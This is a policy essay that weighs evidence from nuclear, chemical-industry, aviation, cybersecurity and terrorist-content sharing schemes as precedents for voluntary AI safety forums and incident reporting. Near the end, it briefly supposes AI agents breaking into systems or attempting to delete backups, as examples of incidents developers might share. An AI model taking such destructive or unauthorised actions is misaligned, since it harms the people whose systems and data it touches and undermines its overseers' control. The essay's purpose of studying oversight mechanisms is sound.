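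These firms are more like AI developers than the utilities of 1979 were. They compete, their designs differ, and most have never built a reactor, so they haven't seen what INPO's advice might save them. Many have only designs on paper, so their absence isn't yet a refusal. Oklo, one of the nine, hopes to join, and INPO has signed confidentiality agreements with seven companies outside its programme. Insurers also use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price, so more firms may join once they have reactors to insure.

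INPO's success may be weakening the state oversight behind it. The NRC's chair in 2026, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has justified plans to reduce government inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If another operator behaves like Philadelphia Electric, INPO will need a regulator that still has enough inspectors to know when to step in.

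### Which of INPO's conditions do AI developers share?

Researchers increasingly compare the nuclear industry with AI. Trout thinks the title *Hostages of Each Other* could describe AI developers too, because one company's disaster could discredit them all. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for the Frontier Model Forum from nuclear power and aviation, and concludes that voluntary initiatives can serve an important function. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that work applying nuclear safety regulation to AI is generally optimistic. But the AI industry lacks several of the conditions that made INPO possible.

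| Condition | Nuclear operators when INPO began | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Mostly local monopolies | Direct rivals for customers, staff and investment |
| Paying for safety | Regulated prices usually covered reasonable costs | Each firm bears the cost and may lose time to rivals |
| Technology | Two main reactor types, which changed slowly | Broadly similar models, which change within months |
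| Regulator | The NRC could shut a plant | No US agency licenses frontier models |
| Insurance | A mutual came to require INPO membership | No comparable requirement |
| Shared reputation | One accident damaged the whole industry | Probably similar, though without a disaster on that scale |
| Number of firms | Dozens of utilities | About six leading American developers |

AI developers have the advantage of being few enough for their chief executives to fit around a table. Their researchers also share a professional background, as did the many nuclear managers who came from the US Navy. Philadelphia Electric, for example, put a veteran of the Navy's nuclear programme in charge of Peach Bottom after the shutdown. People with a common background may find it easier to accept one another's criticism.

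Competition is a harder problem, since an AI forum that borrowed engineers from its members, as INPO does, would let rivals see unreleased models. The forum would also have to revise its criteria much more often than INPO did. A good rating for one model is weak evidence about the next if the next can do far more.

The lack of a regulator matters most when a firm resists its inspectors. A developer in Philadelphia Electric's position could keep its model on sale while it argued with them, and no agency would have to approve a restart. The leading American proposals include a government role, but they copy FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, rather than INPO. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) traces this template from Demis Hassabis's proposal in July 2026 to a plan under review at the White House.

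Trout proposes using insurance to fill part of the gap. A law would require the main developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual they owned jointly, and the mutual would inspect them. Each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so they wouldn't have to rely on one another's goodwill. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research. He concedes that such a mutual is unlikely to form without government intervention, partly because overconfident founders tend to buy too little insurance.

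He also suggests that mutuals prevent accidents better than ordinary insurers, since an ordinary insurer covered operators' liability before Three Mile Island. This evidence is weak because the mutual arrived at about the same time as INPO and stricter regulation. The mutual also insured Peach Bottom's owner throughout the plant's decline. An AI mutual would have to be willing to raise a developer's premium sharply or refuse it cover after a bad inspection, and the law would have to bar developers from operating without insurance.

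## What did the chemical industry's voluntary programme achieve?

American chemical companies, like nuclear operators, suffered for one another's accidents, but they agreed to a much milder programme. Their trade association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989, giving members a long list of duties and letting them judge their own progress. Its effects are easier to evaluate than INPO's because most chemical companies did not join, and the US government collects figures on pollution and serious accidents from both members and non-members.

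The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, wanted to rescue the industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies.

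Responsible Care began with ten principles and six codes. The codes contained over 100 practices, on subjects from emergency planning to customers' safe use of products. They specified what companies had to set up, but not what they had to achieve. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

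Each company graded itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes how the association slowly became stricter. At first members had no deadline, and only a hired consultant saw how individual companies were doing. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice and let one of its committees see the names of the slowest firms. Board members and staff then urged those firms to do more, an approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association says it has never expelled a member.

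From the mid-1990s, members could also ask a team of industry managers and outsiders to visit. The team checked whether a company had, say, a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked.

*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that in 1992 a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 of the members' plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information. Members therefore often signed up to the programme without making openness the routine practice that a norm requires.

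### Dirtier firms joined

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, in which American plants above a certain size report the chemicals they release each year. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's releases with their estimate of what was normal for its size and branch of the industry. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but these members owned about a third of the plants.

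Members were larger and better known than other firms, and more of their business was in chemicals, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But they also polluted more than similar companies and tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. King and Lenox see a danger of adverse selection here.

The 1990 figures are weak evidence that the programme attracted dirtier firms. Every company in the association had to adopt the programme, so many of the first participants were in it only because they had joined a lobby group years earlier. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are more informative, since they knew what they were joining. They were also dirtier than the firms that stayed out, though by a smaller margin than the 1990 members. Firms that left in those years were dirtier than non-members too, so the programme wasn't simply accumulating polluters,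 and King and Lenox found that the mix of members stayed fairly stable.

The programme does not appear to have helped its dirty members clean up faster. From 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to other plants in their branch. The difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. They are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did no good.

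They also made the before-and-after comparison set out in the first section. After the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement in toxic releases rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. The estimated effect of membership is therefore minus 9 points, and it remained significant when they allowed for fixed differences in the same way.

However, the programme may have caused non-members to improve faster. King and Lenox suggest that it could have turned campaigners' attention to companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care helped to clean up the industry while making its own members look bad by comparison. Total toxic releases, weighted for danger, fell by nearly half over the decade. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

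### Correcting for who joined

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for the selection effect. They used the fact that a company joins as a whole, while each of its plants pollutes separately. Suppose local politicians are pressing Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow now loses less by promising to cut pollution, so it is more likely to join. If it does, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If such plants pollute more or less than similar plants outside the programme, membership is a plausible cause.

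Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of decline.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee. Several versions of the calculation showed an increase of 7 to 9 per cent, others showed no clear effect, and none showed a reduction at the average plant. The method also makes the strong assumption that a company like Dow doesn't use what it learns in New Jersey at its plants in Louisiana.

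Neither study can fully rule out that members looked dirtier because they reported more carefully, and King and Lenox acknowledge that this may have happened. Plants report their own releases, so if joining the programme led a company to measure them properly for the first time, its recorded pollution would go up even if its actual pollution didn't. A forum that persuades AI developers to search their logs for incidents could make its members look worse in the same way.

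### Fewer accidents, but how many fewer?

The same two economists found a better result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), using data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, which companies must report to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

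Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, report that members had 1.59 of these accidents a year for every 100 plants, against 1.12 for non-members. But if more dangerous plants were more likely to be members, the raw figures would hide any benefit. To correct for this, the economists looked at the share of a firm's toxic pollution that consisted of hazardous air pollutants, which the law obliges companies to cut. A firm that has to cut its pollution anyway gives up little by joining a programme that demands it. That share shouldn't affect whether a worker falls off a platform or a tank bursts.

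By this method, membership prevented an estimated 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. For accidents linked to chemical processes or to breaches of safety rules that the codes also covered, the estimated fall was 5.75, or 86 per cent.

These figures are too favourable to be reliable. The data contained only 304 accidents in almost 24,000 plant-years, and the results met only a lenient test of statistical significance. They also imply that without the programme, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants each year, almost four times the actual rate for non-members. The implied rate for the narrower group of accidents is even higher, at 6.70, which is impossible because the wider group includes all of those accidents.

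A simpler method, matching member plants with non-member plants that were similar in the recorded data, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. If members would otherwise have had 2.25 accidents per 100 plants instead of 1.59, the programme prevented about three in ten. Matching can't correct for unrecorded differences, but this is the safer figure. Even so, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran value the avoided losses at $180 million a year.

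The benefit doesn't seem to have lasted. When Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010, members no longer had a significant advantage. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. Legal requirements also increased in 1992, when OSHA introduced a process safety standard to prevent chemical accidents.

### Why accidents and not pollution?

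Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation is that preventing accidents saves companies money, but cutting pollution often doesn't. They estimate that an accident causes about $26 million in property damage, and a safer plant also spends less on insurance and legal claims. Managers can prevent many accidents by being attentive, and workers have strong reasons to help, whereas cutting toxic releases usually requires new equipment or a redesigned process. Several of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company might save nothing by releasing less of them.

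Busy managers can overlook even measures that pay for themselves. Responsible Care required chief executives to sign a report on safety and face their peers at regional meetings, which may have been enough to draw their attention to such measures. Pollution control was more like the safety control in the six-firm example, which cost its owner more than it saved, and firms need more than a reminder to pay for a measure like that.

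Visibility may matter as well. An explosion makes the news, and Barnett and King's study suggests that it also lowered other chemical firms' share prices, so those firms had a reason to press careless members. An extra tonne of solvent released from a chimney rarely has that effect. But pollution wasn't hidden, since plants had to report their releases every year, and toxic releases were what the public had mostly worried about.

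None of the studies measured these mechanisms directly. The savings explanation fits the later data best, because if safety measures pay for themselves, non-members should eventually adopt them too and members' advantage should disappear. But a new federal standard could have had the same effect. The contrast between accidents and pollution is also uncertain, because it depends on unreliable accident estimates.

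It is harder to explain why membership might have made pollution worse. King and Lenox call the programme a possible "smoke screen". If outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones, they may stop pressing the bad ones, which can then do less to limit pollution. There is some evidence that officials relaxed. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that OSHA carried out fewer planned inspections at members' plants, and possibly more lenient ones. But OSHA inspects workplace safety, where members seem to have improved, so the lighter oversight can't account for the pollution. It does show that a firm could gain from joining without polluting less.

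### What outside auditors changed

Many critics thought the programme needed an independent check, and in 2002 the association agreed to one. Under the new rules, accredited auditors would visit each company's headquarters and plants. Certification began in 2005. Every member had to complete it by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years.

The association had other reasons to act. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002, so membership was coming to require little beyond what the law already did. King nevertheless believes that his work with Lenox helped. Writing for the Tuck School of Business, he cites a federal report that credits their research with a direct role in helping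 the programme "achieve its promise".

The finished version of the certification study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), used data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 to compare members with non-members. It found that compulsory certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) took the same approach with 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were.

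The accident result is the less conclusive of the two. At the rates above, 1,000 plants would have only 11 to 16 serious accidents a year, so a useful improvement could easily go unnoticed. Both studies could also miss improvements that companies made between 2002, when they learned that auditors were coming, and 2005.

The content of the audits is probably more important. Auditors confirmed that a company had a system for setting goals and working towards them, but the programme still set no limit on pollution, so a company with an unambitious target and excellent paperwork could pass. INPO's evaluators, by contrast, watched operators at work and rated the plant, although they too missed the operators sleeping at Peach Bottom.

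### Weaker and stronger programmes

Other industries' codes ranged from weaker to stricter than Responsible Care. The American textile manufacturers' programme was optional even for members of their association, and about a third took part. Participants only had to describe how they had worked with suppliers and customers on environmental concerns. The chemical distributors' code required members to stop selling to customers whose practices broke it. Nash notes that trade associations were starting to impose codes on suppliers and distributors as a condition of doing business.

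Sustainable Slopes, the programme for American ski resorts, was one of the weakest. It had no outside oversight, specific standards or penalties, according to High Country News' *Ski areas green image not backed by action*. *Is Greener Whiter?* (Rivera and De Leon, 2004) examined the programme's first years and found that participating resorts in the western United States were more likely than others to score badly on an environmental report card from a coalition of conservation groups. Resorts objected that the card ignored much of what they did for the environment. The researchers replied that it was the only independent information available, according to SAM Magazine's *Academics, areas differ on Sustainable Slopes* (2004). Both points are fair, so the finding gives reason to suspect that participants performed worse but doesn't prove it.

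The best results come from ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that companies in any industry can adopt and outside auditors certify. In their 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues single out Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) as the most systematic studies. Both found that certified plants reduced pollution more than uncertified ones. A third study, by King and others (2005), found no link between certification and lower emissions.

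| Programme and outcome | Outside check | Result | How far selection weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, pollution, 1987–96 (King and Lenox) | Optional | No faster improvement among members, perhaps slower | A great deal: members were dirtier from the start |
| Responsible Care, pollution, 1988–2001 (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger) | Optional | 15.9 per cent more pollution | Less, if a firm's plants don't learn from one another |
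| Responsible Care, accidents, 1988–2001 (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) | Optional | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants | A great deal: the estimate more than quadruples with the method of correction |
| Responsible Care, certification from 2005 (Vidovic and colleagues; Li and colleagues) | Compulsory | No detectable change in emissions or accidents | Less: the rule applied to every member, willing or not |
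| Sustainable Slopes, report-card scores (Rivera and De Leon) | None | Participants scored worse | A great deal: a poor record may be why a resort joined |
| ISO 14001, pollution | Compulsory for the certificate | Larger reductions in two studies, none in a third | Considerably: firms that already plan to improve may seek the certificate |

The chemical industry modelled its certification on ISO 14001, and members could choose a single audit that covered both. Similar audits were associated with lower pollution when companies volunteered for them, but made no visible difference when an association required them. The volunteers might have improved anyway, and the ISO researchers faced the usual difficulties in trying to correct for this. Alternatively, a certificate may be worth working for only if it sets a company apart from its competitors, which it can't do when every member of the association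 must have one. The studies covered different industries and years, so they can't settle which explanation is right. But the results from the chemical companies are more relevant than those from the volunteers to a forum that wants to know how an audit affects a reluctant member.

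## When do competitors tell one another about their failures?

An auditor can check that a company has a plan for accidents, but often only the people involved know about a near miss. American aviation has done the most to persuade these people to report them. It began doing so after a crash in 1974. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided crashing in the same way.

### A warning that stayed inside one airline

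On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. When the plane was 44 nautical miles from the airport, a controller cleared it for the approach, and the crew thought this meant they could descend to 1,800 feet immediately. The captain noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch, but the crew decided that the clearance overrode it. The plane hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport, and all 92 people on board died.

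A United Airlines crew had made the same descent in October and landed safely, according to *Boeing 727-231*, a case study by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. The crew realised their mistake afterwards and told United, which had recently set up an anonymous reporting programme. United reminded its pilots that being "cleared for the approach" generally left them responsible for their altitude. It also agreed with the control tower at Dulles that controllers would give flights this clearance only when they were about 30 miles out, and would watch them on radar unless there was more urgent work. United then decided that it didn't need to tell the FAA. NASA ASRS's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) says instead that the FAA was notified. Both accounts could be right, since the tower belonged to the FAA.

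United doesn't seem to have kept quiet to protect itself from a competitor. It gained nothing from TWA's pilots misreading a chart, and there was no established way to warn other airlines quickly. Nobody had the job of passing United's warning to TWA's pilots, who needed it most. But United's silence wasn't the only problem. The controller cleared TWA's flight at 44 miles instead of 30 and then stopped monitoring it, so the arrangement with the tower had evidently not become routine. The investigators also found that the FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers were misunderstanding each other's terms.

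### Confessing to NASA

The FAA announced a confidential reporting programme in May 1975. Pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which had no power over them, to run the programme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it and grants immunity to people who report, while NASA sets its policy and handles the reports.

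A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes what went wrong on a form with a detachable strip for their name. Analysts working for NASA may phone to clear up details. They then date-stamp the strip, return it as proof that the person reported, and keep no record of the name. The report goes into a database that anyone can search. If it describes an urgent hazard, the analysts alert whoever can fix it, as they did in 1996 about ambiguous taxiway signs at an airport in Louisiana. A monthly bulletin retells the most instructive cases.

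Under the immunity, the FAA can't use a report to punish the person who filed it. If the agency learns of the violation in another way, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence, and it isn't available to anyone found in violation in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

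A pilot who has strayed from the assigned altitude, and suspects that radar recorded it, therefore has a selfish reason to report. This makes the system much less vulnerable to free-riding than one that relies on goodwill. It also skews the database, because pilots gain more from reporting a mistake that could lose them their licence than from reporting a hazard they noticed. So the number of reports is a poor guide to how common a problem is.

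In March 1996, airline pilots sent 1,815 of the 2,568 reports that NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received, and controllers sent 83. Over its first 20 years, the system handled more than 338,000 reports, and NASA says it never broke a reporter's confidentiality in that time. It issued over 2,500 alerts, or roughly one for every 135 reports. NASA has no doubt that the system saved lives, which is plausible, though nobody can count the crashes it may have prevented.

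### From single reports to pooled data

Since the 1990s, airlines have also run their own schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAP). An employee reports to a committee that usually has one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA. If all three accept the report, the employee may have to retrain but normally escapes punishment. The committee rejects reports involving crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsehood or intentional disregard for safety. Because the committee knows which crew and flight were involved, it can investigate in more depth than NASA can after returning the identification strip. Employees accept the FAA's presence because it has agreed in writing what it won't punish.

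On its own, a programme like this would not have passed United's warning to other airlines, so in 2007 the FAA and the industry started to pool data in a system called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the system and combines safety reports with data from flight recorders. An airline can compare itself with the industry average without seeing a named rival's results. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that 46 scheduled airlines participate and that the data come from operators that carry out 99 per cent of American commercial airline operations. Airlines also describe problems to one another in person at a closed meeting called InfoShare.

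Pooling data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's National airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that helicopters and airliners there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other more than 15,000 times in a little over three years. The FAA already had the data but had not moved the helicopter route. A year after the collision, the FAA (2026) announced a new safety office to bring together metrics previously kept separate within the agency.

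### How the industry chose what to fix

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) was set up in 1997 to act on such information. The year before, two crashes in the United States had killed 340 people. Its members include airlines, manufacturers, unions, the FAA, NASA and the Defense Department. According to CAST's own slides, members make voluntary commitments and decide by consensus, and the original goal was to cut the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent by 2007.

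*Safer Skies*, an article from the pilots' union ALPA, describes two kinds of joint team in this work. Analysis teams studied past accidents to find measures that might have prevented them, and implementation teams worked out which measures were practical. CAST then compared the cost of the measures with the risk they would remove, and its members agreed on a plan. The members have since adopted more than 100 measures, the most recent 22 based on ASIAS data.

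CAST's members reached consensus on more than minimal measures, probably because they wanted much the same thing. A crash frightens every airline's passengers, and the FAA could write a rule if the airlines refused a measure. Members were also using shared evidence to choose between remedies, which is easier than deciding how much each firm should give up.

By 2007 CAST was reporting that the fatality rate had fallen by 83 per cent. The Flight Safety Foundation (2007), an international non-profit and a participant, put the fall in the risk of fatal accidents at 73 per cent. The figures may differ because the first counts deaths and the second counts fatal accidents, each of which can kill one person or 200.

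Neither figure is an estimate of what CAST achieved. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has fallen by about half in every decade for five decades. If American risk had followed that trend, it would have dropped from a starting level of 100 to 50 in ten years. It dropped to 27 or 17, depending on which figure is right. That leaves a further drop of 23 to 33 points to be explained by everything that was unusual about American aviation in those years, including CAST.

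Even this estimate is generous if the comparison starts in the mid-1990s, because 1996 was an exceptionally bad year and some improvement was likely anyway. The FAA also made a more advanced terrain-warning system compulsory during this period. That system was on CAST's list too, so nobody can cleanly divide the credit between the forum and the rule. But earlier sharing, such as through ASRS, may have contributed to the long-term trend, in which case subtracting the whole trend understates what cooperation has achieved.

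### Cybersecurity: many readers, few writers

American banks, electricity companies and firms in other industries have run information sharing and analysis centres since around 1999. Members report signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website, and the centre can pass them on without naming the victim. The banks' centre has thousands of members. Outsiders can't easily see how much each member contributes, but there are good figures for Automated Indicator Sharing, a similar government scheme that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has run since 2016.

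Participants get a free feed of indicators and can add their own, from which the agency removes personal details. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that only 2 of 188 participants shared indicators in 2017, and only 9 of 252 in 2018 (*DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act*, 2020).

The scheme depends on a few large contributors. It carried 12 million indicators in 2020 but 0.8 million in 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns, The Record reported. By 2024 the total was back above 10 million. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) attributes this mainly to one cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024 and supplied 89 per cent of the public feed. The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 by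 2024.

Some companies stay silent because they fear legal trouble. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines the findings of seven inspectors general, notes that firms worry about regulators, lawsuits and antitrust law. But legal protection was clearly not enough, since only 2 of 188 participants contributed when a 2015 law protecting companies from liability for sharing indicators was fully in force.

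It has also become less dependable since then. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the law lapsed briefly in autumn 2025 and again in 2026. The latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A company's lawyers can hardly approve a permanent reporting process that depends on such short extensions.

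Another reason is that the data aren't very useful. Of the 17 participants the inspectors questioned for the 2020 report, 11 said the indicators lacked the context they needed to decide what to do, and only 5 called the scheme effective or helpful. A company can't learn from an internet address alone who used it, for what, or whether the attack is over. The Treasury received some warnings weeks or months after the attackers had been active. In 2017 and 2018 the scheme had no dedicated staff, and the share of time its manager spent on it fell from a half to a fifth. Participants interviewed for the 2025 report were more positive, but only 10 of the 135 the inspectors approached responded, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply.

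The inspectors don't list free-riding among the barriers to sharing, but the figures are consistent with it. Suppose preparing a useful indicator costs a company $100 in staff time, and the indicator is worth $5 to each of 187 other participants. Sharing it creates $935 of value, but none goes to the sender, which already knows about the attack and receives the feed whether or not it shares. The agency could restrict the feed to companies that contribute, but some would then send useless indicators to qualify. Some participants also didn't share because they lacked the technical means to send indicators through the system.

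### Technology companies and terrorist videos

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is the nearest precedent among technology companies. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017, when European governments were threatening them with new laws. Its main tool is a shared database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images and videos. A member that finds a terrorist video adds its hash to the database without sharing the video. Other members check their users' uploads against the database, and each decides under its own rules whether to remove a match.

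On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, 1.2 million of them at upload. The other 300,000 got through at first. People had cropped, edited and re-filmed the video, which changed its digital fingerprint, or hash, so forum members shared hashes of more than 800 versions.

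GIFCT then adopted a protocol for attacks filmed by the perpetrators. Under the protocol, GIFCT declares an incident, alerts its members, and has them share hashes of the footage as they find it. Members first used it in October 2019, after an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. In May 2022 a gunman in Buffalo, New York, broadcast a shooting on Twitch. Twitch cut him off within two minutes of the first shots, but the video still spread because a copy on Streamable, a smaller video site, drew more than three million views before it came down.

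The founders turned GIFCT into a separate organisation with its own staff, but the companies kept control of the board. Governments and civil-society groups have seats only on an advisory committee. In 2020 Human Rights Watch and other groups warned that governments could use the forum to get lawful speech taken down without going to court. Outsiders can't check the database for this, because a hash doesn't reveal the picture it came from. X, formerly Twitter, gave up its board seat in 2024.

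In 2021 the consultancy BSR assessed GIFCT's effect on human rights. It was concerned that the forum focused too heavily on Islamist groups, and recommended more openness. GIFCT's hash database had relied on the United Nations' list of terrorist organisations, which includes few far-right attackers. GIFCT broadened its criteria that year to cover, for example, attackers' manifestos. This suggests that it responds to criticism, although it had commissioned the assessment. Its counts of hashes don't measure how many fewer people see the videos.

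GIFCT is a weaker precedent for AI incidents than it appears, because its members mostly share information about other people's wrongdoing. Facebook can add a hash to the shared database without explaining to YouTube why its systems missed the live broadcast. Cybersecurity indicators also describe the attacker, though they can reveal that the sender was a victim. An AI developer that reports a break-in by its own agent is disclosing its own failure, so it risks much more.

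### What makes people report their own mistakes?

Of these schemes, only the aviation ones regularly get people to report their own mistakes.

| | Aviation reporting | Government cyber scheme | GIFCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants share | Their own errors, and hazards they noticed | Traces of attackers | Fingerprints of terrorist content |
| Protection for the reporter | Waived penalties and removal of names | Protection from lawsuits, with lapses | Little needed |
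| Who holds the data | NASA or MITRE | A government security agency | A body the companies control |
| What the reporter gets | Immunity, and lessons from others | Nothing beyond the feed everyone receives | Hashes from other members |
| Common regulator | The FAA | None across all industries | None worldwide |
| How alike the failures are | Very: same aircraft and airports | Often alike, but context is missing | Very: often the same video |

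Aviation has every advantage in the table, so the comparison can't show which of them are essential. But the cyber scheme shows that legal protection isn't enough on its own, and GIFCT shows that firms can share information without a common regulator when the information doesn't embarrass them.

Some of the advantages also depend on one another. Immunity attracts pilots because the FAA could otherwise suspend their licences. AI engineers have no licence to lose, so a similar promise from a regulator would mean little to them. They are more likely to fear their employer, so they would need the promise to come from management. The employer is more likely to fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and would need legal protection. The Frontier Model Forum also warns against designing sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger a duty to report to the authorities, since a company would then have a reason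 to withhold information even from its peers.

A common regulator can also act on what it learns. After the TWA crash, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. A forum of competitors could recommend such a device, but an airline could ignore the recommendation to save money.

Whoever holds the incident reports has to be neutral towards both the firms and the authorities. NASA doesn't compete with airlines or punish pilots. A government security agency doesn't compete with companies either, but they may worry about what it passes to the police. If AI developers own the body that holds the reports, each has to trust that its rivals won't learn too much. SAFE's draft would have the exchange's analysts receive the reports, so developers would need to know who employs those analysts and where they might work next.

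Feedback is probably the easiest of these conditions to provide. A pilot gets proof of filing and can read about other crews' mistakes in the bulletin, and an airline learns how it compares with the average. A developer that reported an agent's attempt to delete backups would want to know whether other firms had seen the same thing and what had stopped it. If it got only an acknowledgement, its engineers would soon stop reporting.

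The condition that competitors have similar failures may be the hardest for AI developers to meet. TWA's crews could have used United's warning word for word, because they flew the same approach with the same kind of chart. AI systems share some weaknesses, but others depend on how a company trained its model or set up its internal permissions. A report on those weaknesses that was detailed enough to be useful might reveal part of the product, whereas nothing about the approach to Dulles was a trade secret. Developers would therefore find it easier to start with failures in test environments and in agents' access to outside systems, because a useful warning about these needn't describe the model.

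## Have voluntary forums and commitments changed AI safety practice so far?

AI developers made their first joint promises about safety in July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days later, four of the seven announced the Frontier Model Forum. The forum was partly a way to keep that commitment, so it is hard to tell whether the forum or the commitments led to what its members did next.

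The extent of the changes is easier to judge. From least to most change, a developer can sign a commitment, write a policy, change its routine practice, or keep to a rule even when doing so loses money or delays a launch.

### What the forum can ask of its members

Amazon and Meta joined the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. The forum still had the same six members in June 2026, according to its executive director's testimony to the US Congress (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three tasks: identifying good practice and supporting standards, advancing the science of AI safety, and helping companies, governments and researchers share information. The forum concentrates on severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and it doesn't lobby.

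To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. The forum's *Our mission* page defines these as general-purpose models that outperform all others that have been in wide use for at least a year. The company must also promise to take part in the forum's work and help fund it for at least three years. The most demanding condition is a safety record. As of September 2024, according to the forum's *Membership* page, an applicant had to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, support outside research, and give evidence that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a model's release.

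The members control the forum. Its first tax filing, republished by Siviq, shows that each voting member appoints one director and that only existing voting members can admit new ones. Four of the six directors in the annual report appear from their titles to work in policy or external affairs. They can probably commit their companies to a publication more easily than they can change how engineers train a model.

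Members' fees fund the forum and came to about $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Those totals are consistent with a flat fee of $500,000 each from four members and later from six. If so, no company has paid more than a quarter of the budget, and the forum could keep operating if one member resigned.

Neither the membership criteria nor the tax filing gives the forum power to inspect, rate, fine or expel a member. Companies must meet the safety-record requirement to join, but the forum has not described any later check that they still meet it. A company that stopped supporting outside research after joining could apparently remain a member.

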